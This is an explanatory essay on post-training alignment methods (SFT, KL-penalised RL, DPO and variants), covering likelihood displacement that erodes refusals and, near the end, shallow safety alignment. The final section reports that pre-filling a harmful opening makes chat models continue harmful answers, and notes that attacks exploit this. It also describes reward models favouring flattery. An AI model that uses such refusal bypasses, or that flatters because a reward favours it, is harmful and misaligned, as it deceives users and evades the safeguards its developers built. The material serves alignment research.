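# How understanding of deep learning mechanisms can inform post-training alignment methods

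## What post-training changes and what learning science can say about it

Post-training follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. A pretrained model continues documents, which differs from answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gives the name in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

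Developers use post-training to tidy the format of a model's answers, but also to make the model honest, have it refuse dangerous requests and keep it from flattering users. Getting a model's behaviour to match what people intend is called alignment. But users will ask for things that no training example covered. How the model responds to those requests depends on how neural networks learn, so findings about learning are relevant to choosing a training procedure.

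### How training moves probability between responses

A language model splits text into short chunks called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. For each prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a distribution over responses $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which researchers call its policy. The model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine this distribution. Post-training adjusts the weights, and it changes the model's behavior only by moving probability from some responses to others.

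In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example responses $y^\star$ and adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability, given the tokens before it. The loss has no term for how bad the other responses are. They lose probability only because the total must stay at one.

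Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on responses it generates itself, which makes the data "on-policy". A scoring rule gives each response a number, the reward, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics or code, the rule can be a program that checks the answer or runs the tests. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers usually train a second network, a reward model, on pairs of responses that people or other AI systems have compared. If the reward model gives two responses scores $r_w$ and $r_l$, it predicts that a judge will prefer the first with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reward model only approximates what people want, so optimizing heavily against it can raise the score while quality falls.

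### The KL-penalised objective

Maximising reward alone has an unwelcome solution. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy is then one that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood after SFT:

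$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the new model's responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets the price of a given departure. This problem has an exact solution:

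$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

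Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, a flattering one with probability 0.20 and a plain one with probability 0.80. The reward is 1 for flattery and 0 otherwise, and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5. The flattering reply's weight becomes $0.20 \times e^{2} \approx 1.48$, while the plain reply's stays at 0.80, so flattery's share rises to $1.48/2.28$, or about 0.65. A policy that always flattered would get the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of about 0.80. Its total of 0.195 is slightly worse than the 0.20 from not training at all, whereas the 0.65 policy scores about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 2 the flattering share would reach only 0.29, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would pass 0.999. The penalty therefore controls how far the model moves towards flattery, but doesn't stop the reward from favouring it.

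Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, runs the same formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Developers can then skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Let $s_\theta(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ stand for the reward that the model's own probabilities imply for a response $y$, leaving out the term that cancels. The loss for one pair is

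$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

The two routes agree in the flattery example. A reward gap of 1 means that judges pick the flattering reply about 73 per cent of the time, and the optimum for DPO on a large set of such judgements is the same 0.65. Each DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with the most weight on pairs that the current model ranks the wrong way round. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RL with a reward model. Lambert, who has built several open models with DPO, is slightly less positive. He considers it far simpler and cheaper, but puts its final performance at roughly 80 per cent or more of what RL achieves.

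Developers combine these methods, and the combinations change quickly. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used SFT, then a reward model, then RL. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialists with SFT and RL, then merging their skills into one final model, which learns from the specialists' judgements of its responses. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute used for post-training and RL rises from 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026 (reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

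### What the training examples leave open

The exact solution assumes an optimiser that can set every probability separately, which a real network cannot do because it uses the same weights to answer every prompt. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. They also concede that their account does not explain a pattern from earlier experiments, in which reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The solution specifies the ideal policy but not how training moves towards it.

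A larger gap concerns prompts outside the training set. Both the reward and the penalty are averages over the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$. If all of these prompts ask for comments on a poem, a model that flatters only poets gets the same score as one that also flatters a founder with a hopeless business plan. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, states the general problem: "infinitely many functions can match that data while diverging elsewhere". Which of these functions the model learns depends on inductive bias, the set of preferences that the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and other design choices bring to learning.

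Researchers saw this in language models well before chatbots. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) examined copies of BERT, an early language model, that scored alike on the ordinary test set but very differently on new kinds of sentences. In earlier studies that it reviews, which used small artificial tasks, copies of one architecture could all score above 99 per cent on familiar material yet range from close to 0 to over 90 per cent on unfamiliar material.

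The result of fine-tuning also depends on the pretrained model it starts from. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used Pythia, a family of open models with ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes. Runs of the same size differ only in their random seed. Each model was fine-tuned on the same facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested on combining two facts that it had only seen separately. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 among the models with 160 million parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.54 among those with 410 million. Identical fine-tuning data can therefore produce models that generalize quite differently, though the study tested only small models on an artificial task unrelated to values.

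In a case that does concern values, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were unobjectionable in their original context. One training set had about a thousand examples from settings where selection by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. When the models were then asked about fairness between men and women, an AI judge rated 29.2 to 51.1 per cent of their answers misaligned, up from 0.6 to 3.4 per cent before fine-tuning. After training on advice to keep and share research data, the rate of misaligned answers to questions about users' private data rose from at most 2.4 per cent to between 11.9 and 31.2 per cent.

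Inspecting the training examples one by one would not have caught this, since there was nothing wrong with them. In the privacy case, adding good answers from the affected domain helped, but general safety data did not reliably help, even at four times the size of the training set. This is what we would expect if the training data fit more than one rule. New examples help when they separate the rule the developer meant from the rule the model picked up, and generic examples of safe behaviour are compatible with both. The researchers generated their data to demonstrate the effect, so the rates do not show how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong, though they also report finding the effect in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset.

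The reward can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) write the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, assuming for simplicity that the concepts are statistically independent. Training then multiplies the old probabilities by a separate factor for each concept. If judges prefer accurate replies, and the accurate replies in the dataset also happen to be warmer, training can reward warmth along with accuracy, because a single number per response can't distinguish the two.

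### Looking inside the network

One way to find out which rule a model has learned is to examine its internal computation. A network processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. This list $h$ is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is another list $v$ of the same length, and the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the activations point in that direction. Much interpretability research, the study of what networks compute internally, relies on the observation that many concepts correspond at least roughly to directions.

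A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a network's activations. To build one for flattery, a researcher records activations on flattering and plain replies and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network doesn't necessarily use it.

Steering is a more direct test of whether the model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher takes a direction $v$, often the average activation on flattering replies minus the average on plain ones, and adds a multiple of it to the activation $h$ while the model writes, giving $h + \alpha v$. If the output becomes more flattering, the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour.

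Researchers must name a trait before they can build a probe or steering vector for it, but they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without naming any. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. One feature might respond to apologies and another to Python code. Bhalla and colleagues point out that SAE features, probes and steering vectors can all serve the same purpose in training, because each gives a score for how strongly a response expresses a concept.

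Bakman and colleagues used tools of this kind to explain their result. They isolated each misaligned behaviour as a single vector at one layer. Before fine-tuning, questions about animal breeding and questions about people had similar activations, probably because they share a structure. Fine-tuning shifted both in a similar direction, and moving a question's activations along that direction was enough to activate the misaligned feature. If this holds more widely, similarity between activations before fine-tuning could help predict where a behaviour will spread.

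SAEs trained from different random starting values can learn different features from the same network, and they produce plausible-looking features even for an untrained network. It is therefore best to treat a feature's label as a hypothesis and check it on texts other than those used to choose it.

### From a finding to a procedure

Both of those warnings come from *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper which argues that researchers should study how training produces behaviour instead of patching finished models. *Position* proposes three abilities as signs of progress, each harder than the last: predicting a property of a model from its training setup or early signals, intervening when a training run is heading towards a bad result, and designing a procedure that produces the desired properties.

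Developers can already predict pretraining loss, the average error in next-token prediction, from a model's size and compute budget, but they predict behaviour much less well. For intervention, Biderman and colleagues suggest changing the data when a model is on course to memorise sensitive text. They note that partly trained checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models for predicting what the finished model will have memorised. Design is the furthest from working. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in US labour statistics. Matching the training images to that rate is not enough, and *Position* reports no known training method that achieves it. How much to promise about design seems unsettled even in descriptions of the same paper, since the ICML listing of *Position* refers to procedures that "guarantee" desired properties,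 while the paper's abstract refers to procedures that "more reliably produce" them.

None of the three abilities proves understanding. A curve fitted to past runs can predict the results of new ones, and a search over enough settings can find a recipe that works for reasons nobody knows. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice.

The Pythia experiment is a small example of how diagnosing a problem can suggest a fix. If the representation left by pretraining explains why some seeds generalise badly, supplying a better one should help. The researchers took the worst of the 160-million-parameter models and, during fine-tuning, trained its layer 10 activations towards those of a strong seed. Its score rose to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control that used only regularisation at the same layer and 0.32 for the best seed with plain fine-tuning. There were only four runs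 per condition, but every treated run beat every control. This method requires first training a strong model and knowing that it is strong.

For alignment, the properties to predict are harder to measure than a test score. AISI asks which choices of optimiser or architecture make a model more likely to be helpful or deceptive, and how much its generalisation depends on the random starting weights. It also asks whether measures of a model's complexity during fine-tuning could help predict a change in honesty, and whether a correction at a critical moment is enough or a run needs steering throughout. RL complicates this last question because the training data shift as the model changes. The most ambitious item is a "data distribution compiler", which would work out the training data needed to produce a specified set of properties. A more immediate question is how fast a model loses its safety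 constraints under further fine-tuning, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on that rate. AISI lists both among the questions on which it knows of no prior work.

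## Why preference training can lower the probability of good answers

The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the chosen response and the rejected one. It can therefore fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability drops faster. Several groups had reported this pattern by 2024 and disagreed about its cause. The lost probability must go to other responses, which in safety training can include ones that help with a dangerous request.

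### How one update changes other answers

Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on an example fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Because the network uses the same weights for every answer, each step also changes answers to other prompts. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) expresses this side effect as a product of three terms.

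For each position in a text, the network first computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose the model takes one step on a training prompt $x_u$ with target $y_u$, and we watch its predictions for another prompt $x_o$. For a small learning rate,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u).$$

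The rightmost factor, $\mathcal{G}$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example. In SFT it equals the predicted probabilities minus the target, which is one for the correct token and zero for the rest. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, the step pushes that token up with strength 0.7 and every other token down in proportion to its probability. The push gets weaker as the model learns the example.

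The empirical neural tangent kernel, $\mathcal{K}$, determines how much this push changes the logits for $x_o$. It is the product of two gradient matrices, one for each prompt, which contain the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. It is large when the same weights matter for both prompts, so Ren and Sutherland treat it as a measure of how similar the prompts are to the model. $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$ then converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change, because raising every logit by the same amount has no effect on the output.

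Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A training step on a picture of a 4 makes the network more likely to answer "4" for other 4s and, to a lesser extent, for 9s, which look similar. The step would hardly change its predictions for 7s that look little like that 4.

For language models, Ren and Sutherland apply the formula at each token, given the tokens before it. $\mathcal{K}$ then depends on the responses as well as the prompts, so we can ask how learning one answer changes the probability of a different answer to the same question. They trained Pythia and Qwen models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of various other responses to 500 of the prompts. During SFT, the probability of the target response kept rising. The probability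 of its paraphrases rose at first and then fell, as the push faded and the target took up more of the total probability. Answers to other training questions also kept becoming more probable, so the model became more likely to answer one question with material from another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some of the hallucinations that appear after fine-tuning.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the decomposition to the first token of a response to study over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it to an RL algorithm and derives a score that flags harmful tokens before the update.

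In DPO, only $\mathcal{G}$ changes much, becoming roughly $\beta(1-a)(e_{l} - e_{w})$, where $e_w$ and $e_l$ mark the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses and $a$ is the probability, according to the model's implied rewards, that a judge prefers the chosen one. The upward push on the chosen response therefore equals the downward push on the rejected one. Their strength depends on how well the model separates the pair relative to the reference model, so a rejected response can receive a strong downward push even when it is already very unlikely.

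### The squeezing effect

Consider the downward push alone. Reversing the SFT gradient for response $i$ lowers its logit by $\eta(1-p_i)$ and raises every other logit by $\eta p_j$. After the softmax, each of the other responses has probability

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j\, e^{\eta p_j}}{N},$$

where $N$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. $N$ is also the average of all the multipliers, weighted by the old probabilities, so a response gains only if its own multiplier is above average. The most likely response (leaving out the rejected one) has the largest multiplier and must therefore gain. The others can lose.

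Here is a step of size 1 that pushes down the last of four responses:

| Response | Before | Change in logit | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 0.70 | +0.70 | 2.01 | 0.80 |
| Chosen | 0.20 | +0.20 | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| Unrelated | 0.09 | +0.09 | 1.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.37 | 0.002 |

The average multiplier is 1.76. The chosen response loses almost a third of its probability even though its logit went up. The favourite gains 0.10, of which less than 0.01 comes from the rejected response.

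Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few responses, and when the rejected response is unlikely. If the same step instead pushes down the most likely response, that response falls to 0.60 and the other three all gain, with the chosen one reaching 0.28. This could explain why DPO often works better on-policy, since responses sampled from the model itself tend to be fairly likely, while those written by people or other models often are not. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, similarly traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that training keeps pushing down even though the model already separates them well from the chosen ones.

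The DPO experiments fit this account. Nearly all the responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including paraphrases of the chosen one. The exception was the response formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a larger gain than the target responses had made during SFT (−130 to −90). The most likely tokens reflect the model's tendencies before DPO, and they don't necessarily make a good answer.

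However, the worked example leaves out half of a DPO step, the upward push on the chosen response. If the four responses were single tokens with independent logits, including that push would make the chosen response more likely. Adding 1 to its logit and subtracting 1 from the rejected one's would raise its probability from 0.20 to about 0.41. In longer responses, the two pushes act after different preceding words, so they need not offset each other this neatly. But the chosen response's probability can fall even when each response is a single token, and the explanation lies in how the network computes its logits.

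### When the chosen and rejected responses are too similar

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. It is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, such as the same word with different capitalisation, and catastrophic if it goes to responses with the opposite meaning. They trained models on one-token answers to a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

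A token's logit is the dot product of the network's final activation, called the hidden embedding, and a vector for that token, called its unembedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. Any component the two unembeddings share cancels out of that difference.

To see how this favours "Yes", suppose that each unembedding is a single number on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden embedding towards agreement. If it moves by +1, the three logits change by −3, −2 and +2. "No" gains 1 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 4 on "No". Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which helps the chosen token, so displacement occurs only when the movement of the hidden embedding outweighs this effect.

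For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A higher CHES score means a more similar pair and predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. The derivation assumes training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, which real networks don't allow, so the experiments matter more than the theorem. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by CHES and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more on sets with higher scores and rose on low-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which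 earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the falls.

One worrying experiment used DPO to try to make two chat models better at refusing dangerous requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70 per cent of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training reduced Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out of training.

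Training a model to prefer one refusal to another resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never". The models had written all of these responses themselves, so on-policy data isn't enough to prevent displacement. Similar responses can cause it even when neither is especially unlikely.

### Changing the data

One remedy is to remove pairs with high CHES scores without changing the loss. Longer rejected responses tend to get higher scores, so Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length before filtering the refusal data. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell again, so the method had to discard at least 85 per cent of the pairs. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied group of models also avoided the problem,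 without filtering, which suggests that collecting pairs that differ clearly may help too.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before starting DPO. The DPO loss is again unchanged, but the rejected responses are no longer so unlikely when DPO begins to lower their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model won only 47 per cent of comparisons with a normally trained one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude.

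A more recent test in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) raises doubts about the explanation. In Pythia-410M, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 12.2 when the model was first trained on both responses and by 11.9 when it wasn't. The log-probability of unrelated responses did fall less with this training, by 20.3 instead of 27.6. Training on both responses may still improve the final answers, but in this test it didn't reduce the drop for chosen responses.

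### Changing the loss or the step

The most direct way to support the chosen response is to add its SFT loss to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w).$$

The extra term rises whenever the chosen response becomes less likely. Adding this term stopped refusals from falling in the SORRY-Bench experiment, although filtering increased refusals more.

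Even when this kind of loss keeps the chosen responses likely, the model can get worse at other tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs about company filings, averaging log-probabilities per token so that length alone couldn't separate the pairs. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96 per cent of the increase in the gap between chosen and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed, but it fell by 30 percentage points on a task that required the model to assign one of five short labels to each question. This may be because the preference data mostly rewarded long analytical answers, but Yuan did not run the same training without the SFT term and does not attribute the drop to a particular cause.

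Mouiche and Bahi weaken the downward push instead, and only where it does the most harm. In the notation of the previous section, where $s_\theta(y)$ is the reward implied by the model's probabilities, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - g\, s_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50(\bar p - 0.10)\big),$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response. At a mean of 0.20 the gate $g$ is about 0.99, so training proceeds almost as normal. At 0.01 it is about 0.01, and the downward push nearly disappears. The optimiser treats the gate as a constant within each step, which prevents it from lowering the loss by manipulating the gate. Another version computes the gate from the least likely tokens in the response.

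| Training on Pythia-410M | Chosen | Unrelated | Growth in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| DPO with gate | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |

The first two columns of results give changes in log-probability, and a fall of 11.9 divides a response's probability by about 150,000. With the gate, there is a small rise instead, and unrelated responses are largely unharmed, but the gap is smaller. Cal-DPO, an older variant that trains the implied rewards towards fixed targets, achieves nearly the same without a gate. Plain DPO has the largest gap in the table and also does the most damage, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how well training has gone.

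*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a more general one. Let $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. Each response adds $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t)$ to the penalty. For KL, $f(t) = t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at $t = 1$, where the probability is unchanged. This does no harm when the penalty covers all possible responses, because their probabilities must add up to one. But the paper proves that the DPO loss also corresponds to an optimization problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every response in it, which is likely given how many there are, the best solution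 to that problem cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to 0.37 of its original value or less.

They therefore propose a penalty whose minimum lies at $t = 1$ or above. Their choice, $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, gives a loss called SquaredPO, which is the DPO loss with $\beta$ divided by $t$ separately for each response. When the chosen response loses probability, its effective $\beta$ rises, which resists a further fall. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts with each method and compared the results with the original model. After one pass through the data, DPO won 51.8 per cent of comparisons and SquaredPO won 50.8 per cent. After four passes, DPO won only 34.7 per cent, while SquaredPO won 51.0 per cent. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. The condition on $f$ is necessary for preventing displacement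 but has not been proven sufficient. SquaredPO hardly improved on the original model at any point, so its benefit in this experiment was protection against overtraining, and stopping DPO after one pass would have worked about as well.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's objective and change where the optimiser measures its gradient. In a simplified model, they show that downward pushes enlarge the prediction error fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. Their method, logits-SAM, counters this by moving the output-layer weights $W$ a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss and computing the update there:

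$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\!\left(W + \rho\, \frac{\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\lVert \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \rVert},\; \theta\right),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the other weights. This adds only 2 to 3 per cent to training time. On a dialogue dataset, the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the human-preferred responses rose from 56.4 to 60.5 per cent. A value of $\rho$ that is too large makes results worse than plain DPO on some measures, so it needs tuning.

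Luo and colleagues also returned to the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, which makes theirs the most relevant of the 2026 results for safety:

| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on pairs filtered by CHES | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The two remedies work better together than either alone. But with plain DPO, this model lost only 3.5 points on the training prompts, compared with almost 26 in the original experiment. Luo and colleagues trained for a single pass and filtered out half of the pairs instead of 95 per cent. The training settings seem to heavily affect how severe displacement is and how much data one has to discard to avoid it.

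### Do the variants beat plain DPO?

Yuan cites a result that appears to count against this whole line of work. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of DPO, including plain DPO, and found none significantly better than the plain version.

Li compared DPO with 19 variants by training a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on preference pairs built from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and measuring the share of test problems it answered correctly. Li ran each variant five times with different random seeds. Because 19 comparisons give 19 chances of a lucky result, Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by 19. Plain DPO scored 49.8 per cent. Only SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model, differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

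The top two variants, ORPO and DPOP, scored about 4 points above DPO, but the differences missed the corrected significance threshold. Li states that the design could detect differences of one point, which is hard to reconcile with a four-point difference failing the test. ORPO and DPOP both include a term that supports the chosen response, which should help if the displacement account is right. This is suggestive, but I would not put much weight on a pattern found after seeing the ranking. A software bug also fed the training data in the same order whatever the seed, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses in all five runs. Li fixed the bug and repeated some of the main comparisons, but only for a few variants.

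Li used each variant's published default settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage. An earlier study, *PORT* (2024), tuned each method separately on the same maths benchmark and also found no gain. DPO scored 58.9 per cent, ahead of three variants at 54.6 to 56.4. ORPO was one of the three, so its first place in Li's ranking may be weak evidence that it is better. Rankings also changed with model size. In Li's smaller comparison across sizes, SimPO was the worst of the preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, partly because the SimPO-trained model had learned to format its answers correctly.

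None of Li's tests covers safety, including refusals, honesty and flattery. The 20-variant comparison measures only GSM8K accuracy, and the other experiments add harder maths and general reasoning benchmarks. Li also did not test CHES filtering, the gate, SquaredPO or logits-SAM. Maths accuracy is a poor measure of displacement, because a model can move probability from one correct solution to another without lowering its score. Moving probability from a refusal to a harmful answer, however, immediately makes the model less safe.

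Li's advice to use plain DPO seems reasonable for training a model to solve maths problems. The diagnosis has already been useful for training refusals, because it identifies a kind of preference pair to avoid, and removing those pairs reversed the damage in two separate studies. Both studies used the same benchmark and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so we don't yet know how much of the benefit carries over to larger models with more varied safety data.

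## Why alignment training is shallow and how later training erodes it

Filtering preference pairs can raise a model's refusal rate, but that rate only measures cases where the model begins its own answer. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful response's first token to zero and leaves every later token at probability one. The whole response then has probability zero, but if anything puts that first token in place, the rest follows with certainty. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use this extreme case to explain what they call shallow safety alignment, and report finding a milder version in two widely used open chat models.

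### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained (base) versions, using HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. To see what training had done to the rest of a response, they took ready-made harmful answers and computed, at each position $k$,

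$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

When the chat model and the base model were given the same harmful text so far, their next-token predictions diverged widely for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. A few words into a harmful answer, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a similar decline in divergence in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5.

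Base models look much safer when their answers begin with a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but only 2.1 per cent when Qi and colleagues started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Pretraining had already taught these models how a refusal continues, so safety training could get most of the measured benefit by changing the opening. A harmful opening has the opposite effect. The Llama chat model produced harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0 per cent when given the first 40. Several kinds of attack work by getting the model past its usual refusal opening.

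Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write SFT examples don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In RL, the reward and the KL penalty are both averaged over the model's own responses, so once harmful openings become rare, their continuations hardly affect the objective.

### Why later tokens learn less

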